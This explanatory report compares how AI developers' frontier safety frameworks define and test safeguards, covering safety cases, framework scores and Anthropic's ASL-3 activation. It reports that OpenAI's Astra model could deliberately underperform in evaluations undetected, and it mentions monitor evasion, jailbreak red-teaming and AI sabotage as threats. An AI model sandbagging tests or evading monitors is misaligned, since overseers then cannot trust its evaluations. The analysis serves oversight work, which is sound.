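OpenAI set out its procedure in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). When a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm and chooses safeguards against each one. It also chooses a measure of how well each safeguard works and "an efficacy threshold". For a biology classifier, the threshold might be the largest share of dangerous questions it is allowed to let through. These thresholds are the closest thing OpenAI has to a pass mark, but the framework doesn't give a value for any of them.

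The company then compiles a Safeguards Report, which should match each route to harm with the safeguards against it, describe how well they work, assess the remaining risk and note any limitations in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group considers this report alongside the model's capabilities, the harm they could cause and the risk that other developers' models already pose. It recommends deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. It can also ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, or suggest a more limited release.

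The group takes other developers' models into account, so safeguards it once found insufficient could later pass if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protection. OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly any requirement it lowers for this reason, and to stay more protective than the competitor.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI would still have followed its procedure if the chief executive released a model against the group's advice and the board did nothing.

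### What OpenAI promises and what it gives as examples

OpenAI's framework has several pages of tables about safeguards, but much of what they contain is optional.

| Part of the framework | Status |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before a High model's release | Promised |
| A Safeguards Report, a review by the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by leadership | Promised, though leadership can act without the group |
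| Refusal training, automated monitoring, account bans and identity checks | Examples |
| Human approval of a model's actions, limits on its internet access and other safeguards against misalignment | Examples |
| Red-teaming, jailbreak bounties and other tests of these safeguards | Examples |
| Security practices such as multi-factor authentication, access logs and third-party audits | Required for High models |

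For misuse, OpenAI suggests three claims it could make about each known route to harm: that users can't get the dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, and that the people with access won't misuse it. One claim can be enough, so OpenAI could release, without a classifier, a model that answers dangerous biology questions if it gave access only to researchers it had vetted and judged that sufficient. That might be a safe way to release a specialist research tool, which is a good reason not to require a classifier every time.

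OpenAI's suggested tests are more precise than the word "sufficient". They include how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts an attacker can create without detection. Each could have a numerical threshold, such as a fix within 24 hours, but OpenAI gives none and describes the list as illustrative.

The security section is firmer, since OpenAI writes that it "will require" the listed practices. Staff must use multi-factor authentication and managed devices, and someone must be on call around the clock to respond to incidents. An auditor could check these requirements. But access to a High model only "may require" additional approvals, so the safeguard that would stop one authorised employee from copying the weights is optional.

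OpenAI used to have a simpler test, which was to rerun its capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It abandoned this approach in version 2, calling it "flawed". The change makes sense, because a model that refuses plainly worded test questions will score low even if an easy jailbreak restores all its abilities. But the old method produced a score that OpenAI could compare with its capability thresholds, and the new method has no equivalent.

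### The tests at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's test also depends on how much risk is left. When it introduced version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would develop safeguards along with a safety case, an argument that they had reduced severe risks "to an acceptable level". A corporate governance body would review the safety case before general release. Version 3.0 added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 has separate steps for assessing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it. This separation is useful because it keeps an estimate of the risk from being treated as a decision to accept it. But "acceptable" has the same gap as "sufficiently minimized". The review in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still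 relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out, decided whether the company had met the ASL-3 standard. They had less room for interpretation than OpenAI's leadership, because the standard specified what red-teaming had to show. But if Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it promised only to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime.

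Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has relied on "strong arguments" that the company itself judges. Mowshowitz reads the new version as giving senior executives, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust "veto points" over big advances in capability, and concludes that the policy's central principle is trust. Several vetoes are better than one, but the people who hold them have no more of a written threshold for sufficient safeguards than OpenAI's leadership has.

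### What a sufficiency test should contain

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards set out five steps, the last of which is deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. They divide safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as a programme for finding and fixing jailbreaks, keep the other two kinds working. The developer should explain in writing why its safeguards meet its requirements and will continue to meet them. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence, and then to critique the final justification.

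OpenAI's procedure covers much of this but is weaker on the regular reassessment that the institute recommends. OpenAI will review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working, but it doesn't commit to checking them on a schedule.

The principles don't set a pass mark either. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says the remaining challenge is that developers need to know what to measure and what result is good enough for a given level of risk. To address this, the institute wrote an example safety case with Clymer and other outside researchers.

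### How a safety case for misuse safeguards works

Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In the simplest safety case for AI, the developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Once the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to argue that the safeguards make the model safe.

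In their example, Clymer and colleagues start from one main claim, that the AI assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain kind of large-scale harm above a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

1. The assistant can add to this risk only by helping novices along one particular route, such as making a certain kind of weapon.
2. If the developer keeps its safeguards in place and follows its procedures, the added risk from that route stays below T.
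3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place, or improve them, for as long as the model is available.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. The evidence comes from the red-team method described earlier, which measures how long testers need to evade the safeguards. Answers score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

Banning testers' accounts would make this test erratic, because they would spend much of their time opening new ones. The developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned, lets them continue, and adds time to their score. A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

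The developer then converts the delay into an estimate of risk. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, so the integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards reduce the risk by making the same progress take longer. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unprotected model, and r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts R for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with T.

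As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and each needs answers to 60 requests to have a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected model, they can get two answers a day, so this takes 30 days. If 40 of them would persist that long, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.4 a year. Now suppose safeguards add a day of evasion per request. The same progress then takes 90 days, and if only five people would persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.05. If there would have been 0.02 attacks a year without any AI, the safeguarded model adds 0.03 a year, or about one attack every 33 years. If T is 0.05 extra attacks a year, the developer could release the model.

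The developer also has to plan what to do if the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues give it one month to respond once the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. When they simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak with their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A response within a month was therefore soon enough. The approach wouldn't work for harm that someone could cause within days, and they leave that problem open.

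### How strong the evidence is

Much of the evidence is weaker than the example's structure suggests. The developer relies on "expert assessment" to show that it has identified the only dangerous route, that the test requests are representative and that the numbers in the risk model are conservative. These judgements can matter more than the red-teaming. In the invented case above, if 15 people would persist for 90 days instead of five, the added risk would be 0.13 attacks a year instead of 0.03, well above the threshold, even though the red team's results would be the same. Nobody can directly observe how long would-be terrorists are willing to spend on jailbreaks.

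Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that making every estimate cautious could lead developers to "cry wolf". They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right, at least when the developer publishes the inputs, because critics can then dispute a specific input, such as the figure of five persistent attackers, rather than a general claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

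The example assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does after release, partly because models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade its monitors in those tests, and it found Astra better aligned than its predecessor overall. Even so, a developer writing this safety case today could no longer rely on models being unable to deceive their testers, and would have to rely more on the example's other argument, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause harm.

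The evidence that safeguards will stay in place is also weak. It consists of the developer's own procedures and a judgement that outsiders probably cannot remove the safeguards. The more realistic danger may be that the developer itself loosens a classifier after customers complain about blocked requests.

OpenAI now wants to use safety cases for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The company is working on a framework to codify the practice.

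### Can a demanding test replace a list of measures?

Lists of measures go out of date, and a developer can install everything on one and still leave a dangerous gap. A sufficiency test addresses the risk itself. The argument for relying on the test alone has three premises:

1. The developer can set a limit on the remaining risk and measure whether its safeguards meet it.
2. The people who apply the test will reject safeguards that fall short.
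3. Outsiders can see enough of the evidence to tell whether the safeguards passed.

If all three hold, a framework can leave out the list without becoming any weaker.

Critics object that developers measure a lot but rarely set a pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's misuse safeguards "fine directions" but finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says the industry as a whole has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

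OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards for Astra, the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It let through about a fifth as many requests, and OpenAI had classifiers and other monitoring behind the model's own refusals. But OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too low. If Astra had refused 80%, that would still have been a large improvement, and readers couldn't have told from the framework whether OpenAI should release it.

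Supporters of sufficiency tests can reply that this is a fault in how developers write the tests. OpenAI already chooses an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and could publish it before testing starts. Clymer and colleagues show where to set an overall limit, T, but don't propose a value for it. GovAI sketches a set of "safeguard levels" that would combine results from across a developer's protections and show which attackers they are adequate against, giving deployment safeguards a scale similar to RAND's for weight security. The reply works in principle, but the largest developers haven't yet adopted such a test.

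The company that builds a model also decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. If it has spent heavily on the model, it loses money every week it delays release, and the executives who feel that pressure are the ones who make the decision. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires that red team members have no incentive, such as shares in the company, that could distort their work. By that standard, an executive who owns shares is a poor choice to judge the results.

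Letting the developer decide is partly justified because it knows its system best and will suffer if the safeguards fail, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A better justification is that other people can supply or challenge the evidence. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation and may seek outside expert opinions. In November 2026 it also announced embedded assessments by four outside organisations, covering its safeguards among other things. These checks make bad results harder to ignore, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership still decides and can accept a risk that every adviser considers too high.

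**Developers rarely publish enough evidence to support the third premise.** *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared companies' disclosures about their protections against biological misuse. It found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though not a full safety case, and that Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on any model above the High threshold, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

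Developers have good reason to withhold a detailed account of how a classifier fails, since it would help attackers, but they can still publish test results. An attacker would learn little from a statement that experts needed 60 hours to get past a safeguard, whereas a critic could compare that figure with a published minimum of 100 hours. GovAI recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, how easily testers bypass them and how often they block harmless requests. Companies should report separately on each major way they offer the model, because a version for vetted scientists may have weaker filters than the public one.

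To answer all three objections, a developer would publish its limit in advance, let someone independent decide whether the safeguards met it, and release the main results. Even then, dropping the list entirely would be risky, because the test can go wrong without anyone noticing. In the invented example, a developer that expected five persistent attackers but faced 15 would pass its own test with more than four times the added risk it had calculated. If its framework also required a few basic measures, such as a classifier and two-person approval for access to the weights, those would still be in place even though the estimate was wrong.

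## How precisely do the developers' frameworks compare?

SaferAI, a research organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, has published what is probably the most detailed comparison of the frameworks' wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, revised in 2026, scores twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. It gives quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 scores, so readers can check the basis for each one.

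A developer scores 0% if it doesn't mention a subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if its text is exemplary. The other possible scores are 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. A developer gets less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Fourteen of the criteria directly concern safeguards, covering either the result a safeguard must achieve or the measures the developer will take.

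### The main safeguard score also covers testing

The study's score for "risk treatment", the dimension that covers safeguards, ranges from 5% for xAI to 41% for Anthropic, with a median of 21%. But half of that score is for monitoring, such as how often a developer tests its models, whether it checks that safeguards still work, and which results it shares.

Without the monitoring half of the score, Amazon comes first with 38%, followed by OpenAI with 37% and Anthropic with 32%. Amazon scores only 8% for monitoring, which lowers its risk treatment score to 23%. Anthropic scores 51% for monitoring, partly because it was the only developer to set its testing schedule by both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Anthropic's overall lead therefore doesn't show that it describes its safeguards more precisely than other developers.

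The four criteria in the table below relate more directly to that question. A target is the result a safeguard must achieve, and measures are what the developer will build or do. The table is sorted by score for security measures.

| Developer | Security target | Security measures | Deployment target | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
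| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Cohere | 25% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Magic | 50% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

### Few developers give both a target and the measures to reach it

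G42 scores 90% for its security target and OpenAI scores 10%. G42 states what each of its security levels should achieve, such as making it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored group could steal the model weights. OpenAI lists security practices for models at its High threshold but, according to Stelling and colleagues, doesn't state what level of security would be enough.

OpenAI and G42 both score 50% for defining their security measures. OpenAI scores 25% for evidence that its measures are good enough, and G42 scores 10%. The study's combined security score also counts this evidence, so OpenAI scores slightly higher on it, 40% to 34%.

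Amazon and Meta differ in the opposite direction. Amazon describes its security measures over nearly three pages, including the certified encryption equipment described earlier. It verifies some of them with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software does what its specification requires. Meta scores 75% for its target because it specifies how tightly it will restrict access at each risk level, but only 10% for the measures that would enforce the restriction.

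Across all twelve developers, the correlation between the two security columns is only about 0.16, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. No developer scores 75% or more in both. For example, an outsider could check Amazon's encryption without learning exactly which attackers Amazon expects its security to stop. G42 specifies the attackers but gives an outsider less to inspect.

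G42's 90% score warrants some caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses. G42 also gets credit for having a target at each level, even though "highly unlikely" is hard to test.

### Security is more exact mainly at the top

The combined security scores run from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon. Scores for deployment safeguards run from 10% for Naver to 40% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues conclude that developers specify security more precisely than deployment safeguards, and suggest this is because security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice.

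That explanation is plausible, but it fits the best texts better than the typical one. The median combined score is 27.5% for security and 25% for deployment. Only Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA define their security measures more exactly than their deployment safeguards, while five developers do the reverse and four score the same on both. Amazon and Microsoft run large cloud businesses and have long had to explain their security to customers. Developers can evidently write exact security clauses by borrowing from existing practice, but most haven't.

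Deployment safeguards also vary more from one danger to another than security safeguards do. A company can write one description of how it encrypts weights and apply it to every model. But classifiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks have to block different requests, so each needs its own description.

Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere list deployment safeguards such as refusals and output monitoring, but don't specify which ones apply at which capability level. If a company already monitors the outputs of all its models and its framework just lists "output monitoring", a reader can't tell whether a model that reaches a dangerous capability level will get any extra protection.

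### Hardly any developer gives a number

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks for numerical deployment targets, such as "jailbreak success rate must be <1%". Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10%, and the other ten developers scored 0%.

xAI's score of zero is surprising, because its 2025 framework set a numerical limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. The score may be zero because the criterion requires a number at every capability threshold and xAI's limit covered only some dangers. But a minimal reference scores 10% on this scale, and xAI's framework seems to merit at least that.

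Meta's current framework includes illustrative test scores, while xAI's section on these weapons no longer gives a figure. If the frameworks were scored again, Meta might well rank above xAI on this criterion.

Numbers are nearly as rare for security. Google DeepMind scores 50% for linking its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, Anthropic scores 10%, and the rest score zero. The 50% seems generous, because the level numbers only rank attackers.

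### Safeguards against misaligned models score lowest

The median score for safeguards against models that act on their own goals is 6%. OpenAI scores highest at 30%, followed by Google DeepMind at 22% and Anthropic at 14%. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for describing what such safeguards should establish, for example that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. They point out that these are goals for the model's behaviour, not measurable thresholds.

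Google DeepMind has become somewhat more specific since the study. The version that SaferAI scored mostly described research in progress. In version 3.1, the company promises periodic risk assessments once a model is so aware of its situation, and so able to evade basic oversight, that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. If it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable, it "will" apply more safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. That is a firmer commitment than a list of measures it "may include", but the company still decides which risks are unacceptable. The trigger for the assessments is also unclear. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls its definition "notably vague" and asks which tests would show that a model had reached it.

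### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored only what developers wrote, so a company with excellent security will score badly if it doesn't describe that security, and a company can score well even if it breaks its promises. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results.

The scores also depend more on whether a framework includes a commitment than on how good that commitment is. A developer could describe a weak classifier in great detail and get a high score for defining its measures. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much developers disclose in their frameworks than of how well the frameworks protect people.

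The scores also depend on judgement, and a single judgement can change them substantially. If the reviewers had given OpenAI 75% instead of 50% for defining its security measures, its combined security score would have risen from 40% to 55%, and its risk treatment score from 38% to nearly 41%, almost level with Anthropic's. Small differences between developers therefore mean little. The gap between Amazon's 90% and xAI's 0% for security measures is too large to be explained by differences in judgement.

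Many of the texts have changed since the study, which is its most serious limit for a reader today. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and both companies have since replaced them. Meta and xAI also published new versions in 2026. OpenAI's scores are less out of date, because OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework to its new Astra model on 1 September.

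### What other ratings add

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. It grades nine companies on a range of safety practices, with safety frameworks as one category.

| Developer | SaferAI, risk treatment | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | B- |
| OpenAI | 38% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | C |
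| Meta | 20% | C- |
| xAI | 5% | D |

The two ratings rank these five companies in the same order, even though several of the companies published new texts between the assessments. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't confirm the individual scores, because the institute grades whole frameworks, not just their safeguards. The institute also doesn't grade Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA or G42, so its ratings can't confirm that Amazon describes its security best.

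The ratings differ more on how good the leading frameworks are, since a B- sounds much better than 41%. SaferAI describes its criteria as an aspirational benchmark, and took them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices. Both organisations nevertheless find some of the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute reports that even the fuller new frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

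The institute's lowest grades give little information about a framework's text. The institute gives a D to xAI and a D- to Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, even though Z.ai wasn't among the twelve developers with a framework in Zhu's September count.

Ratings that cover more than the framework can produce quite different results. SaferAI's overall scores, which include risk identification and governance, are 21% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, since other ratings also count things like safety research and model cards. A company may deserve credit for its research, but that research doesn't show an outsider what its framework requires.

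### Eight frameworks side by side

The next table compares the text of the frameworks. The rows for Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA describe the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed before February 2026, which may no longer be current.

| Developer and version | Security safeguards | Deployment safeguards | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Protections at least as rigorous as today's; recommends roughly RAND SL4 to the industry for its most dangerous thresholds | For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | What makes an argument "strong"; which safeguards will prevent sabotage |
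| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A list of required practices at High, including access logs and third-party audits | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk; specific safeguards are examples | Which attackers security must stop; pass marks; sufficient safeguards at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A level based on RAND's for each critical threshold, with examples of measures | A process for choosing, testing and approving safeguards | Which measures are compulsory; how much risk is acceptable |
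| Meta (April 2026) | Tighter access to the weights, with a limit for cost and feasibility at Critical | Must reduce risk to "moderate"; gives illustrative test scores | What counts as a "material" contribution to harm; binding scores |
| xAI (June 2026) | Encryption, role-based access and monitoring for unauthorised transfers | Refusal training, built-in instructions and filters, "as appropriate" | How much protection it owes against states; which safeguards each model gets |
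| Microsoft (version in the SaferAI study) | Specific measures for high-risk models | A general list; the company tests models again with safeguards in place | How well deployment safeguards must work; which apply at which level |
| Amazon (version in the SaferAI study) | Detailed measures, including named encryption standards | A general list; the company tests models again with safeguards in place | Which deployment safeguards apply at which level; numerical targets |
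| NVIDIA (version in the SaferAI study) | Measures in moderate detail | Measures in general terms | Clear targets for either family; evidence that the measures are enough |

An auditor could verify specific security measures at several of these companies, such as OpenAI's access logs, xAI's encryption or Amazon's certified equipment. The deployment column contains much less that an auditor could check. Anthropic's commitment about its classifiers is the clearest in that column, since Meta gives its test scores only as an example.

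NVIDIA's framework is the hardest to compare with the others. METR notes that it emphasises risks in particular domains and doesn't focus solely on catastrophic ones. A measure in NVIDIA's framework may therefore address a different kind of harm from a similar measure in OpenAI's.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework lists security levels in a table, but the company may accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The framework gives no method for weighing them. Google DeepMind also writes that it may determine specific safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need.

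### How Google DeepMind's text has changed

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The September 2025 version (3.0) made several safeguard clauses less precise.

The clearest example concerns what happens after a model's release. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind listed the information it would use to monitor whether its safeguards still worked:

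- incidents of misuse and attempted misuse
- results from continued testing of the safeguards
- statistics about its own monitoring and escalation
- updated analysis of the threats

Stelling and colleagues document that version 3.0 replaced this list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". Version 2.0 also stated that the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat analysis, whereas version 3.0 states that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary".

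The change would matter if, for example, red-teamers found a reliable jailbreak six months after a model's release. Under version 2.0, an employee could cite the promise that red-teaming would be used in the safety case, but under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could leave the safety case unchanged and argue that it hadn't considered an update necessary.

Version 3.1 reverses a little of this. Google DeepMind now mentions incident information as part of its monitoring and promises to send material updates to a safety case for internal review. But it still says only that it "may" update safety cases and safeguards.

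Version 3.0 also made it harder to tell who approves the safeguards. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and version 3.1 uses the same phrase. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the newest text doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Version 3.1 recommends stronger security than its predecessors, but it is not much more precise. It raises the recommended level for misuse risks from RAND's SL2 to Level 2+, though the measures it adds are only examples.

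Version 3.1 also introduces lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, so that Google DeepMind starts applying safeguards before a model could cause severe harm. The safeguards at these levels have to be "proportionate", but the framework doesn't specify much about what that involves.

### xAI became more exact about measures and less exact about results

xAI's first revision weakened its text. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the August 2025 version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Reading a full report is very different from attacking a classifier to see whether it works. The August version also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that xAI "may" do so.

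Later revisions are harder to judge. SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its security measures because xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". The June 2026 version of xAI's framework adds specific measures, so it would probably score higher, even though xAI has dropped its earlier statement about stopping theft by non-state attackers.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can improve its practice while simplifying its public text, and that some changes may correct poorly designed promises. They recommend that developers publish a log of changes with reasons. Without one, readers have to guess whether xAI removed a promise because it found a better safeguard or because it no longer wanted to keep the promise.

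### OpenAI's safeguards are changing faster than its framework

OpenAI has changed the wording of its main safeguard requirements less often, but it now describes its safeguards in more than one document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has its own sections on safety mitigations and security, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's planned rewrite of its Preparedness Framework could make the text much more precise. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is strengthening its monitoring throughout development and introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier. It is also applying stronger safeguards when it scales up post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model's abilities and behaviour. Some of its new practices already have numerical targets, such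 as the 30-minute target for alerting staff. If OpenAI made that target a requirement of the framework, an auditor could check the alert logs against it.

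## What happened when thresholds were crossed?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to apply their safeguard clauses to real models. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI began treating its models as High capability in biology that July and in cybersecurity in February 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Outsiders can compare the framework text in force on each date with what the company disclosed to see whether they could have predicted or checked the safeguards.

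### How Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described this as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

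The policy set separate standards for deployment and security. A version open to the general public had to pass intensive red-teaming, while a version for internal use or for sufficiently trusted users needed only access controls and monitoring, as Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog. The security standard required Anthropic to keep the weights "highly protected" against non-state attackers. A reader could have predicted from this that testers would attack the public version, but not which protections it would have.

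Anthropic's non-binding plan from October 2024 was a much better guide to the safeguards announced in May 2025. In the plan, Anthropic said it would run classifiers on requests and answers in real time, require more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and let only approved software run on employees' computers. The announcement included all three, plus a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which wasn't in the plan.

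That limit works because the weights are a very large file. A thief would need about 22 hours to copy one terabyte at 100 megabits per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, so a lower limit gives the company much longer to notice. In its announcement, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and gave no figure for them. It also mentioned more than 100 security controls but described only a few, so outsiders learned what kinds of security it had built but could not judge how strong that security was.

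The deployment safeguards were easier to examine because anyone with an account could try to get past the classifiers. But a few successful jailbreaks wouldn't prove that Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, which was that attackers should be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently.

### A footnote about insiders

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had changed the security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, amended a footnote listing the attackers that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required protection against a skilled employee who wanted to sell the weights for personal gain, or a less skilled one working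 for a foreign government.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objected at the time that the company had quietly lowered its requirements just before it had to meet them. He took "sophisticated insiders" to include any employee with access to systems that process the weights. The policy didn't specify which systems those were, so the exclusion might cover a large share of the staff.

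Anthropic argues in the policy's changelog that neither of the dangers that called for ASL-3 security required protection against these insiders. For weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that the relatively few employees capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't involve stealing weights.

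The second argument is stronger than the first. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that with a patch, as it might with a jailbreak. How likely this is depends partly on how many employees could do it. Suppose 50 people can copy the weights, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5%. With 500 people, it is about 39%. Anthropic's argument may well hold if the group is small and carefully vetted, but the changelog doesn't give its size.

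The edit also left ASL-3 covering a narrower set of attackers than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disgruntled employees. This is one of the most important differences between the two levels, which a reader might assume are roughly equivalent because both are numbered three.

None of this shows that Anthropic's actual security became weaker. Two-person authorisation makes theft harder for insiders as well as outsiders, and the October 2024 plan included an insider threat programme and simulated insider attacks. Anthropic may have kept all of these while promising less. In explaining the change, Anthropic didn't say whether it could have met the old standard by 22 May, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the standard because the protection was unnecessary or because the protection wasn't ready.

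This argument was possible only because the policy named the attackers. To remove a group from the list, Anthropic had to change the text, and it logged the change. Version 3.4 describes the security part of ASL-3 as "a number of noteworthy security controls", so Anthropic could now stop protecting the weights against some of its employees without changing that description.

The newer policy offers a partial substitute. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy changes, usually in a later Risk Report. Readers might therefore still learn of a reduction in insider protection, but months afterwards, and only if the earlier report had described the protection and Anthropic considered the change noteworthy.

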